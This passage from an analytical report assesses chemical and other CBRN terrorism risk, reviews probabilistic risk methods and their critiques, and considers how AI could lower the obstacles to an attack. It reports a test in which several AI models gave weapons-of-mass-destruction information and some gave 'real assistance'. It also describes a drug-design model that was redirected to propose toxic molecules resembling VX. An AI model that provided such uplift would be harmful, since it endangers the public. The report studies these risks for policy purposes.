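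Lone criminals have done much more damage. Binder also describes a database of 541 individuals who used or sought CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, whatever their motive. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 were criminals, 27 had a known ideology, and 21 had unknown motives. Twelve of these lone actors killed five or more people each, and all twelve were criminals. Together they killed 203 people, so at most one of them can have killed 100 or more.

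START's newer database of criminal events has 71 entries, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and individuals were responsible for 87 per cent of them. Together the events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Binder notes that some of the large casualty counts were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference. He also found that the events often involved insiders, people whose jobs gave them access to materials or victims.

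These cases weaken any argument that lone actors cannot cause mass casualties because no lone terrorist has done so. They also bear on whether lack of knowledge holds lone attackers back. Only one of the twelve deadliest is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks it unlikely that the others did. But the National Academies, using an earlier version of the data, found that better-educated perpetrators were more likely to use an agent successfully, and that those with a college education caused far more injuries. Both findings rest on limited data. Education is unknown for 393 of the 541 people in Binder's database, and the earlier version recorded it for only 84 of the 398 people involved in chemical incidents.

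### Have amateurs tried to make nerve agents?

Jogalekar writes that there are no publicly documented attempts by amateurs to produce sarin or other nerve agents, but that police have uncovered more than a dozen plots involving ricin, a plant toxin. He attributes the difference to controls on materials rather than a lack of chemical knowledge.

This is wrong as a statement about everyone outside governments, because Aum Shinrikyo made sarin. The National Academies' tables list 20 incidents involving sarin, including four uses, and 14 involving VX, another nerve agent, including nine uses. Many of the remaining entries may reflect only interest in the agent, and a use does not prove that the attacker made the agent.

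Jogalekar is more likely to be right if "amateur" means a person working alone or at home. The National Academies do not break down nerve-agent incidents by type of perpetrator, so we can't test that narrower claim with their figures. Even if it is true, the reason could be a lack of interest rather than the controls on materials.

### Reasoning from zero events

When something has never happened, statisticians often use the rule of three to work out how likely it could still be. Suppose that *n* independent attempts each have the same probability *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If *p* were higher, the chance of *n* failures would be less than 5 per cent, so 3/*n* is a 95 per cent upper bound on *p*.

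None of the 27 ideological lone actors in Binder's database killed five or more people, so the upper bound on their chance of doing so is 3/27, or about 11 per cent. The table applies the rule to this and other groups. The ricin figure comes from *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), which cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s. The biological and radiological figures are POICN counts reported by Gupta and colleagues.

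| Cases | Outcome that has not occurred | Number of cases | Upper bound (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological lone actors, all CBRN weapons | Five or more deaths | 27 | 11% |
| Ricin plots and incidents | Mass casualties | 40 | 7.5% |
| Radiological plots | 100 or more casualties | 42 | 7% |
| Biological plots | 100 or more casualties | 89 | 3.4% |

An upper bound is not an estimate. The true probability for the 27 could be 1 per cent or one in a million, and the record would look the same. Nor does the bound cover injuries. It also mixes people who released an agent with people whom the police arrested first. For the eight lone actors who used chemicals, the bound is much weaker. If none of them killed five people, as Binder's data imply, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 31 per cent. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too high for such a small group.)

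Under this rule, a short record of failures cannot show that an attack's probability of success is very low. It would take about 1,000 failures in a row to show that the probability was no higher than 0.003, the feasibility of the hypothetical attack in the previous section.

To deal with the zeros, Gupta and colleagues instead looked at the few smaller attacks and chose 4 per cent as a reasonable upper bound for biological plots and 2 per cent for radiological ones. The biological figure is close to the bound from the rule of three. The radiological figure is less than a third of the rule's bound, so 42 plots without a mass-casualty attack are not enough on their own to justify it.

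An upper bound can use the number of years instead of the number of attempts. If nobody acting alone tried to make a nerve agent in the 35 years from 1990 to 2024, the upper bound on the rate of publicly known attempts is 3/35 a year, or about one every 12 years. But with no attempts on record, there is no evidence about how often they would succeed.

### Undetected plots, foiled plots and a changing world

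Databases rarely include people who consider a chemical attack and give up unnoticed. If there were 387 such plots in addition to the 387 recorded, the share of plots that led to use would fall from 55 to 28 per cent, and the share that caused 100 casualties from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent. The number of mass-casualty attacks a year would not change, because there would be twice as many plots, each with half the chance of success. Large attacks are hard to miss, so the record is a better guide to their frequency than to the number of attempts or the chance that each succeeds. If AI raised every plotter's chance of success by a tenth of its previous value, the added expected harm would be the same whether there were 387 plots or 774.

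False reports cause overcounting. Ackerman and Pinson assume that the press tends to sensationalise CBRN cases, which puts events in the database that did not happen as described. A false report of a large attack raises both the recorded frequency of attacks and the casualty count.

Foiled plots are harder to interpret. Of the 387 chemical plots, 173 ended before anyone used an agent, some because police stopped them and others because the plotters gave up. If all 173 had gone ahead and reached 100 casualties as often as the others did, there would have been about nine more mass-casualty attacks, or 20 in total. Counting foiled plots as failures is correct when estimating feasibility under present policing, because being caught is one way to fail, but it is misleading when judging whether the plotters could have made the weapon work.

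Abandoned plots also provide some evidence that plotters switch from CBRN to conventional weapons. Binder counts 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and at least 12 of them led to a plot with conventional weapons. He suspects that other conventional attackers had also considered CBRN weapons first, without anyone finding out.

According to Binder, ideological CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. All recorded attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. An average of 12 chemical plots a year since 1990 therefore overstates the recent rate, although some recent cases may not have become public yet. The National Academies, with data up to 2020, saw no sign that the threat was disappearing. Much of the variation came from surges in attacks by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007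 and Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. A new group of that kind could quickly reverse the decline.

Nearly all of the record also predates capable chatbots, and START cautions that past trends may not reliably indicate the future threat. Alexe describes an early case of AI use, a ricin plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up in November 2025. The main suspect, a doctor working with two accomplices, had consulted at least one AI chatbot as well as ordinary search engines, but had not managed to isolate the toxin. A single foiled plot is not enough to establish whether the chatbot improved his chances.

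### Why the largest attacks matter so much

Expected harm depends on how large attacks are as well as on the share that reach 100 casualties, because an attack with 5,000 casualties counts fifty times as much as one with 100. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 10,878 terrorist attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. The average was about 12 casualties, but the largest attack caused 5,213.

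They found that the sizes of the larger attacks follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the frequency of attacks of size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. α is about 2.48 for attacks with at least 47 casualties, and about 2.38 for attacks with at least 12 deaths. Above these thresholds, the chance that an attack is at least a given size falls about 30-fold for every tenfold increase in casualties, and about 24-fold for every tenfold increase in deaths.

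This decline is slower than that of the bell curve that describes people's heights. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if heights followed a power law with about the same average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Their fitted values imply that about 1.4 per cent of attacks that hurt anyone would reach 100 casualties and about 0.05 per cent, or five of the 10,878, would reach 1,000. The 11 September attack in New York, with 2,749 deaths in their data, looks less exceptional because the curve implies a roughly 26 per cent chance of at least one attack that deadly during the period they studied. Moving the exponent by two standard errors in either direction changes this estimate to 15 or 44 per cent.

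Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. For any exponent between 2 and 3, the average size of an attack is finite but the variance is infinite, so one extreme event can shift the average of even a long record. With the exponent for casualties, the largest tenth of the attacks above the cut-off would account for nearly half of the casualties from all attacks above it. An assessor who averaged the chemical attacks from a period without one as large as the Tokyo attack would probably underestimate the expected harm from the next one.

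### Do chemical attacks follow the same law?

Clauset and colleagues' data cover all kinds of terrorism, mostly bombs and guns. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) reports that attack sizes follow power laws within types of weapon, but with different exponents. The pattern does not hold within regions or tactics, such as hostage-taking. The exponent for terrorism as a whole therefore cannot simply be applied to chemical attacks.

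Only about 40 per cent of the 214 chemical attacks, or roughly 86, caused confirmed injuries, and 11 of those reached 100 casualties. That is about 13 per cent, nine times the 1.4 per cent for terrorist attacks in general. The comparison is rough because the databases differ and many chemical casualties are mild. It does suggest that a chemical attack that hurts anyone is unusually likely to hurt many people, even though it often kills none.

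Eleven large attacks are too few to estimate a separate exponent for chemical attacks. If the true value were 2.48, the standard error would be about 0.45, compared with 0.07 for all terrorism, and the plausible range would be about 1.6 to 3.4. At the lower end of that range, the expected number of casualties per attack would be infinite.

That is physically impossible, so the curve must bend downwards at some size. The limit for chemicals in general is high. The 1984 industrial accident at Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,700 people and injured perhaps 20,000, according to the National Academies. The limit for a lone actor is presumably far lower, because it depends on how much one person can obtain and release.

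How much a limit on casualties matters depends on the exponent. Suppose mass-casualty attacks start at 100 casualties and follow a power law with an exponent of 2.48. The average would be about 308 casualties with no upper limit, 276 with a limit of 5,000 and 239 with a limit of 1,000, so even the strictest limit lowers it by less than a quarter. With an exponent of 2.1, which data on 11 attacks could not rule out, the average would be 1,100 with no limit, 424 with a limit of 5,000 and 306 with a limit of 1,000. The lower the exponent, the more an estimate of expected harm depends on how large an attack one person could physically carry out, which cannot be determined from counts of past plots.

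## Estimating attack probabilities when attackers adapt

Analysts cannot use past plots to work out the probability of an attack that nobody has yet carried out, or how that probability changes when a city improves its defences. Governments instead use probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts break an attack into steps, ask experts how likely each step is, and calculate the overall probability from the answers. *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in the Department of Homeland Security* (Bennett, 2007) traces the method to a 1975 study of nuclear power plants, which put the chance of a complete core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a rate too low to measure directly.

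An attacker can look at the defences and choose another target, whereas a pump works or fails regardless of what the safety analyst expects. Risk analysts disagree about whether a method built for equipment such as pumps can account for attackers who adapt.

### How an event tree works

The method centers on an event tree, a branching diagram of the order in which events might happen. Each branching point is a question, such as which type of target the attackers choose or whether the police stop them, and each branch is one possible answer. Every branch has a probability, which may depend on the branches before it. A complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its branches. The four-step example above is one such path. A full tree also includes the paths on which the attackers choose another weapon, give up or get caught.

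The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built its first large tree for biological weapons. According to Abbas, Tambe and von Winterfeldt, in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, the department examined three methods in early 2005, had a panel of experts review them, and settled mainly on probabilistic risk assessment. It had to deliver the first assessment by January 2006. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review, explains how the assessment worked:

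1. Analysts divided an attack into 17 stages, from how often a group attacks, through its choices and preparations, to the attack itself and the response. Five of the stages gave the authorities a chance to detect or stop it.
2. Experts, most of them from the contractor Battelle, estimated the probability of each branch and how uncertain they were about it.
3. Separate models estimated how many people each scenario would kill.
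4. A computer picked a value for every branch at random from within the experts' uncertainty, calculated the whole tree, and did this 500 times.
5. Analysts ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths, and gave a range for each.

In theory the tree had up to 350 million paths for each agent, but many ended early, and the number of scenarios ranged from 1,184 for one agent to 192,928 for another. Given that attackers used the agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and killed tens of thousands of people or more. At that probability, a scenario with 20,000 deaths adds two millionths of a death to the total. The ranking therefore depends on adding up many tiny products of probability and deaths, none of which anyone can check against experience.

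### What is public about the chemical assessment

The Chemical Terrorism Risk Assessment uses the same approach. In Bennett's outline, its tree starts with how often a group attacks, then covers the choice of target and chemical, followed by acquisition, release and detection. A consequence model then estimates the harm, taking medical countermeasures into account.

Mobility Engineering's *Preparing for the Consequences of a Chemical Attack* describes a tool for estimating casualties that covers 184 chemicals and 37 representative targets. The tool draws random values for conditions such as the weather, population density and evacuation times, and repeats the calculation many thousands of times. This produces a range of casualty counts for each scenario instead of a single figure, which matters if a few combinations of conditions cause most of the harm.

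The government keeps the results secret. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of a federal comparison of hazards, took its figures for chemical attacks from a 2011 assessment that combined the department's chemical, biological and radiological work, but left them out of the public version. The public version does state that the frequency estimates count only attacks in which someone releases a chemical, and exclude plots that the police stop and devices that fail. The estimates therefore already include one part of feasibility, the chance that an attacker gets as far as a release, and an assessor who multiplied them by that chance would count it twice.

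The draft also reports that the 2010 chemical assessment concluded that many chemicals harm people within minutes, which leaves little time to help. The assessment also found that faster detection or delivery of treatment could reduce the risk significantly where symptoms take longer to appear.

### The 2008 and 2024 reviews

No comparable outside review of the chemical model is public. The nearest substitute is the National Research Council's 2008 review of the biological model. Its committee recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it. The committee also advised against extending it to chemical or radioactive threats, which it considered qualitatively different.

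The committee's main objection was that experts had to guess what terrorists would choose. It argued that the probability of each choice should instead be calculated from what the attackers want and what defences they can see. In the department's model, if scientists discovered that an agent was much deadlier than they had thought, the estimated deaths would rise but the probability of terrorists choosing it would not change. The guesses also mattered a great deal, since they gave three of the 28 agents a combined 80 per cent chance of being chosen.

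Other criticisms concerned the mathematics. If an initial attack succeeds, each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the series ends with the first failure, then the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ = 0.9. The department's formula gave 1.25, and its contractor's proposed replacement gave 91.

The committee also saw no point in asking experts for a range around each probability. An expert who thinks a branch's probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 can simply answer 0.1, because the expected deaths are the same. This is correct for a single branch, but when several branches depend on the same skill, multiplying their average probabilities can understate the chance of passing them all. An assessor who is unsure of attackers' skill therefore still needs the ranges, and needs to know which branches share the uncertainty.

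Finally, the department had divided all its results by an undisclosed constant so that the agents' risks added up to 1. The results showed which agents were worse than others, but not how bad any of them was. If better detection cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published figures would change. Such a scale is useless for judging a small change in feasibility, because a rise that affected all agents equally would not show up.

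DHS (2008) replied that the committee had misunderstood much of the work. It admitted one mathematical mistake but said this had not affected the results. It also said that a simpler analysis it had run in parallel confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities. This is evidence that the department's two methods were consistent with each other, but both could still be wrong.

The National Academies' 2024 study of chemical terrorism examined the government's strategies and did not audit the risk model. It concluded that the FBI and its partners had stopped most domestic chemical plots, but that nobody can identify every threat in advance. In the chapter on identifying threats, the committee warned that the absence of attacks does not prove that a strategy works.

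The National Academies committee's main recommendation on risk was to revise the assessments to show where the country was accepting more risk. National strategy had shifted from terrorism towards competition with China and Russia, and the committee expected funding to follow. It found that, as of June 2023, the department had not updated its 2019 chemical defence strategy to reflect the change. It also called for budgets that separate chemical from biological work. An assessor who used the department's older estimates as a baseline for AI's effect would be relying on figures that the committee thought needed revision.

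### Cox's objections to the formula

Many terrorism assessments reduce the tree to three numbers (threat, vulnerability and consequence) and multiply them. Cox criticised this practice in a 2008 paper, and his later work with Gerald Brown restates the main objections. One objection is that the three numbers are correlated, and ignoring the correlation can reverse a risk ranking.

Multiplying the average chance of an attack by the average chance that it succeeds can underestimate risk when attackers wait for moments when success is more likely. Suppose that two sites would suffer equal harm from a successful attack. The first site's guards are away half the time, and attackers strike only then. In those periods, the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds are both 0.4. In the others, both are zero, so each averages 0.2. At the second site, the chances are always 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying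 the averages gives 0.04 for the first site and 0.06 for the second, which makes the second appear riskier. But the first site's average chance of a successful attack is actually half of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08, which is higher than the second's.

The formula also omits costs. A site with a high score may be almost impossible to protect, while spending the same amount at a site with a lower score could halve the risk there. Brown and Cox add that the formula gives no guidance on how to divide spending among several defences. These objections apply more strongly to using the product to set priorities than to using expected harm to describe risk.

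### When protecting one target moves the attack

Better data could solve the problem of correlation, but adaptation is harder because the attacker's choice depends on what the defender does. In an invented example, someone will attack one of two stations, and a successful attack would cause 300 casualties. The chance of success is 0.4 at the first station and 0.3 at the second. Experts estimate a 70 per cent probability that the attacker will choose the first station. The defender has enough money to reduce the chances of success by a total of 0.3, either at one station or split between the two.

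| Defence | Expected casualties if the 70–30 split stays fixed | Expected casualties if the attacker picks the weaker station |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 120 |
| All spent on the first station | 48 | 90 |
| Divided so that both chances fall to 0.2 | 60 | 60 |

An analyst who treats the 70–30 split as fixed would spend all the money on the first station and expect 48 casualties. But an attacker who notices the new defences would go to the second station instead, and the number of casualties would be 90. Dividing the money between the stations would result in 60 casualties whichever one the attacker chooses.

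This problem can arise even if the attacker does not see the defences. In an example by Brown and Cox, an attacker can use plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Without any defence, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from both to 200,000. Plan B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so defending against B looks best.

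But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. Four times in ten, the attacker will learn that it won't and will try A instead. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defence saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn little in advance, B remains the attacker's better option, and the defender should concentrate on it. The right defence therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know.

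In the example, research raises the attacker's chance of success from 60 to 72 per cent, although neither plan has become any easier. Good advice about which plan will fail, whether from an AI model or a knowledgeable friend, can therefore raise feasibility without improving any step. Attacks are least frequent when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will sometimes find that neither works and decide not to attack. Brown and Cox describe this case as the one with the lowest risk, but the chance of a successful attack is still 72 per cent.

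Historical success rates can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox imagine a record in which attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and those of type B only 11 per cent:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

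Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. Both groups succeeded about twice as often with type B. If stronger defences against type A pushed everyone to type B and these rates held, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29 to 49 per cent. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers preferred the method that failed more often, so it shows a possible outcome rather than a typical one. It is still relevant to chemical plots, because a method's low past success rate may reflect who tried it.

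Brown and Cox also point out that publishing a ranking of likely attacks can change which attacks are chosen. If attackers assume that the defender has prepared for the top-ranked attacks, they will avoid those attacks, making the ranking wrong. If they instead trust the defender's judgement of what is likely to work, they will choose the top-ranked attack, so even a random ranking would prove correct.

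### The defence of probabilistic methods

Barry Ezell and four co-authors had defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), the article to which Brown and Cox responded. Steve Bennett, one of the co-authors, had managed the biological assessment, and Brown had served on the committee that condemned it. Ezell and his colleagues considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, for terrorism as much as for earthquakes or machinery.

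Ezell answered the criticism in a letter, which Brown and Cox (2011) quote and dispute in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. He wrote that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when they estimate probabilities, and that toy examples do not prove that the critics' methods would work on a real assessment. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both points about the examples are fair. A counterexample proves that the formula can give bad advice, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

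The alternative is to calculate the attacker's choice. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's proposal for a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least harm. The right-hand column of the table of two stations is a small example of this calculation. The National Research Council offered three models, including one with a third level, in which the defender also responds after the attack. If the defender does not know what the attacker has learned, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. In their example of plans A and B, the divided defence leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths under the possibilities they consider, while defending only against B could lead to 342,000.

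DHS objected that such models assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most damage. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect, but nobody has data on these. The objection is particularly strong for lone novices, who are unlikely to foresee the results of each choice and, as Ackerman and Pinson found, tend to attempt what they think they can manage. A model of a perfectly informed attacker gives a cautious upper estimate for such people, although even a novice can notice that an entrance is guarded.

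Most specialists DHS consulted wanted to keep event trees. DHS reported that five of them, including Garrick and Paté-Cornell, agreed that the trees were useful for analysing terrorism. Two others, Bier and Haimes, had reservations about relying on event trees exclusively, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. DHS organised the poll to answer its critics, so it is weak evidence of what the whole field thought. Combining methods is still sensible, because event trees were designed for questions similar to whether an attacker can complete a technical step, while the choice of target or weapon calls for a model of the attacker's decision.

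### How experts are asked for probabilities

Both kinds of model need numbers from experts. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for obtaining them in a way that others can check. Bennett describes the department's version, which it took from a 1991 study of reactor accidents. The experts first meet to share information, agree on what each question means, and practise expressing beliefs as probabilities. They study the evidence for a few weeks, meet again, and give their estimates individually. They then discuss the differences and may revise their estimates. Finally, analysts combine the estimates and record the experts' reasons.

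Some forms of elicitation also test experts with calibration questions, whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert might give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. If only four of ten ranges contain it, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than once in 5,000 tests. The best-known scheme, Roger Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow. Bennett's outline includes training and practice but no step for scoring experts or weighting them by score.

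Weighting has a large effect when the probabilities are small. If three experts put the chance of success at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, their ordinary average is 3.7 per cent, while their geometric mean, which averages the ratios between them, is 1 per cent. If the scores justified weights of 70, 20 and 10 per cent respectively, the weighted average would be about 1.3 per cent, and nearly four-fifths of it would still come from the third expert. An assessor who reports only the average hides how much it depends on one person's opinion.

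People find probabilities below 1 per cent especially hard to judge. They rarely see enough cases to learn the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and a vivid story makes an event seem more likely. A 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The format of the question also matters, because someone who answers in whole percentages cannot express anything between 0 and 1 per cent.

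Ordinary scoring does little to correct errors in estimates of very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, an expert who says 1 per cent overstates expected harm tenfold, but the error adds less than 0.0001 to the average penalty.

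Event trees help by replacing one tiny probability with several moderate ones. Few people could directly estimate the four-step attack's 0.3 per cent chance of success, but they might be able to estimate the chance of each step. However, errors in the same direction multiply, so an expert who overstates each of the four probabilities by half will overstate the final result by a factor of about five.

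### How accurate the estimates have been

Supporters of these methods cite their record in engineering. Bennett says that NASA's managers abandoned a probabilistic analysis of the space shuttle in the 1980s, and that later events proved the analysis right. But unlike attackers, engineered parts can be tested repeatedly and do not change their behaviour in response.

The evidence on human conflict is much less encouraging. Brown and Cox read Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political judgement as showing that experts' probabilities for what other nations, combatants or leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. Tetlock's experts were forecasting political events, so the finding is relevant to attackers' intentions and choices, but it is little evidence of how well a chemist can judge whether a novice could complete a laboratory task.

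A high accuracy figure can mislead when the event is rare. A US military research programme on predicting international crises aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. An evaluation quoted by Brown and Cox found that crude models came close to that target by assuming that each country's situation would not change. Those models missed every new outbreak of conflict. In the four-step example, someone who predicted "no successful attack" every year would be right 97 per cent of the time, and almost as often if feasibility rose by a quarter.

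## Which obstacles to a chemical attack AI could lower

An expert estimating the chance that an attacker succeeds at one step needs some idea of why people fail at it. A lone attacker may know too little, lack practical skill, be unable to get controlled materials, fail to deliver the agent as planned, get caught, or give up. A chatbot's advice helps with some of these obstacles much more than with others.

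| Obstacle | What advice could change | What advice could not change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The time it takes to find, understand and combine published information | A novice's inability to tell a right answer from a wrong one |
| Hands-on skill | Explanations of why something went wrong | Lack of practice, and problems the attacker doesn't notice and so can't describe |
| Access to controlled materials | The range of options a plan considers | A supplier's refusal to sell |
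| Delivery | The quality of the plan | Conditions on the day, and the lack of any safe way to rehearse |
| Avoiding detection | How often the attacker has to ask other people for help | The traces that purchases, and the chats themselves, leave behind |
| Persistence | Discouragement after a setback | The cost, danger and exposure of each further try |

AI models help most clearly with knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, finds that general-purpose AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to chemical and biological weapons. It also finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the risk, partly because weapon makers still face material barriers.

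Some of that information may go beyond what a search engine would find. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the journalist Peter Bergen describes a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. The test assessed only the models' answers, which an attacker would still have to put into practice.

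AI could make plotters harder or easier to catch. Alexe notes that intelligence services have traditionally watched for visible signs such as unusual purchases and suspicious laboratory activity, whereas early research with a chatbot happens in private. But the company that runs the chatbot may see it. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries were about poisons.

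Few of these people can have been planning a terrorist attack. The historical record shows an average of about 12 ideological chemical plots a year worldwide, so if even a tenth of several hundred users had been planning one, they would have outnumbered the plotters in a normal year. Some may have wanted to harm someone they knew, but that record would not include such cases.

An attacker who keeps trying may succeed without becoming more skilled. Alexe reports that analysts think chatbots can make people with some relevant background less uncertain and more confident. A person who would have given up might then try again, though misplaced confidence could also lead to a failed attack.

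Help with production could raise the feasibility of a chemical attack much more if production is the main obstacle than if delivery is. Jogalekar regards making a nerve agent as the hard part and delivering it as comparatively easy. The National Academies drew nearly the opposite lesson from Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin but killed far fewer people than it had hoped.

### Controls based on fixed lists

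Jogalekar argues that software for designing molecules and planning their production weakens any control on materials based on a fixed list, because it can find options that the list does not cover. A chatbot cannot supply chemicals, but in his view the boundary between knowledge and access is "porous", so knowledge can partly replace access.

The lists change slowly. Jogalekar points out that 27 months passed between the first use of Novichok, a newer family of nerve agents, and its addition to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The convention's general purpose criterion still covers an unlisted chemical, but inspectors and suppliers are less likely to be looking for it.

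A written plan is only a prediction that a method will work, so it does not remove the bottleneck by itself. Suppose that in the four-step example, step D is getting the materials, with a probability of 0.1, and step C is making the agent, with a probability of 0.3. A plan that avoids the controls raises step D to 0.3, so feasibility triples and expected harm rises from 9 to 27 casualties a year. But an untried method may be harder to carry out than an established one. If this lowers step C from 0.3 to 0.1, expected harm returns to 9. The bottleneck has moved from access to skill, and an assessor who checked only whether the plan avoided the controls would wrongly report a threefold increase in expected harm.

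The argument is stronger if AI also helps with the harder method, and Jogalekar thinks it will. He concedes that some of the tools are at an early stage and that licences have kept many of them inside institutions, but he expects chatbots to let people use chemistry software through ordinary language. He also expects models to pick up some practical know-how from their training data. He is forecasting that several obstacles will weaken together, and evidence about planning software alone cannot confirm that.

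### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

The best-known evidence that AI can design chemical weapons predates ChatGPT. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had a model that proposed molecules for new drugs. A Swiss government institute for protection against chemical weapons wanted to know how such technology could be misused, so Urbina's team set the model to favour toxic molecules instead of safe ones.

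Urbina told Chemistry World that he left the search running overnight and found thousands of molecules in the morning. The model generated about 40,000 in all. Some closely resembled the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that a good number would be more toxic than VX. The researchers made none of them, so their toxicity was not tested.

Bergen quotes one critic, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who objected that a list of chemicals does not show that anyone could make them, or that they would be stable and effective. She noted that drug companies use the same method and find few compounds worth producing among millions.

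Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough of them. This is the stronger objection for lone actors, because someone who cannot make a known agent gains nothing from 40,000 unknown ones unless one of them is easier to make. The experiment that generated them provided no evidence of that.

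The researchers concluded, in a passage von Csefalvay quotes, that it was possible to design "virtual potential toxic molecules" with little effort, time or computing power. The experiment supports that conclusion, which was narrower than many of the headlines. It shows that specialists with professional software could turn a medical tool to a harmful purpose almost overnight, but it provides very little evidence about novices.

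### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW followed the subject for years before it set up a dedicated group. A series of discussions led to a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and then to a temporary working group that started in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 members from 14 countries and published its findings in March 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026).

The group found that the need for extensive practical experience and the difficulty of obtaining materials, specialised equipment and supplies had historically limited the illegal production of chemical warfare agents. It concluded that AI can now make planning technically easier and faster, which supports Jogalekar on planning. On the physical obstacles, the group was more concerned about how the technology might develop than about what it can do now.

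Its main concern there was automated laboratories. Some companies use robots to run experiments that customers specify over the internet, and a RAND study that the group cites identified 15 organisations offering such services. In "self-driving" laboratories, AI also chooses the next experiment. Customers who never touch the equipment need less manual skill, so automated laboratories could lower an obstacle that a chatbot alone does not.

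Both kinds of laboratory are still most common in advanced research. The group cites a review that found the safety and security concerns manageable if operators take precautions and people remain accountable. A company that runs experiments for others can also check its customers' identities and refuse suspicious orders, while nobody does this in a home laboratory. The effect on risk therefore depends on how carefully the companies screen their customers.

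The group made 16 recommendations. It wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell planning software, paying special attention to products that anyone can use without verification, and to give national authorities a list of warning signs of misuse. It also suggests that the OPCW explore using AI to study chemicals related to known agents, including threats that the schedules miss. A few months earlier, Jogalekar had similarly urged regulators to judge chemicals by their biological effects instead of their structure.

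Many of the other recommendations concern the OPCW's own work, such as processing governments' declarations, identifying chemicals and training inspectors. The organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It can warn software companies and advise governments, but it cannot require companies to check their users.

### How much protection does tacit knowledge give?

Hands-on skill is the hardest obstacle to assess. Much of it is tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to put into words, such as a sense that a procedure is going wrong. If most amateurs fail because they lack this knowledge, even a perfectly accurate chatbot will make little difference. Researchers have debated this mainly in relation to biological weapons.

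In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They divide technical work into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can describe these in words. They also asked three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task involving a virus and judged the guidance accurate.

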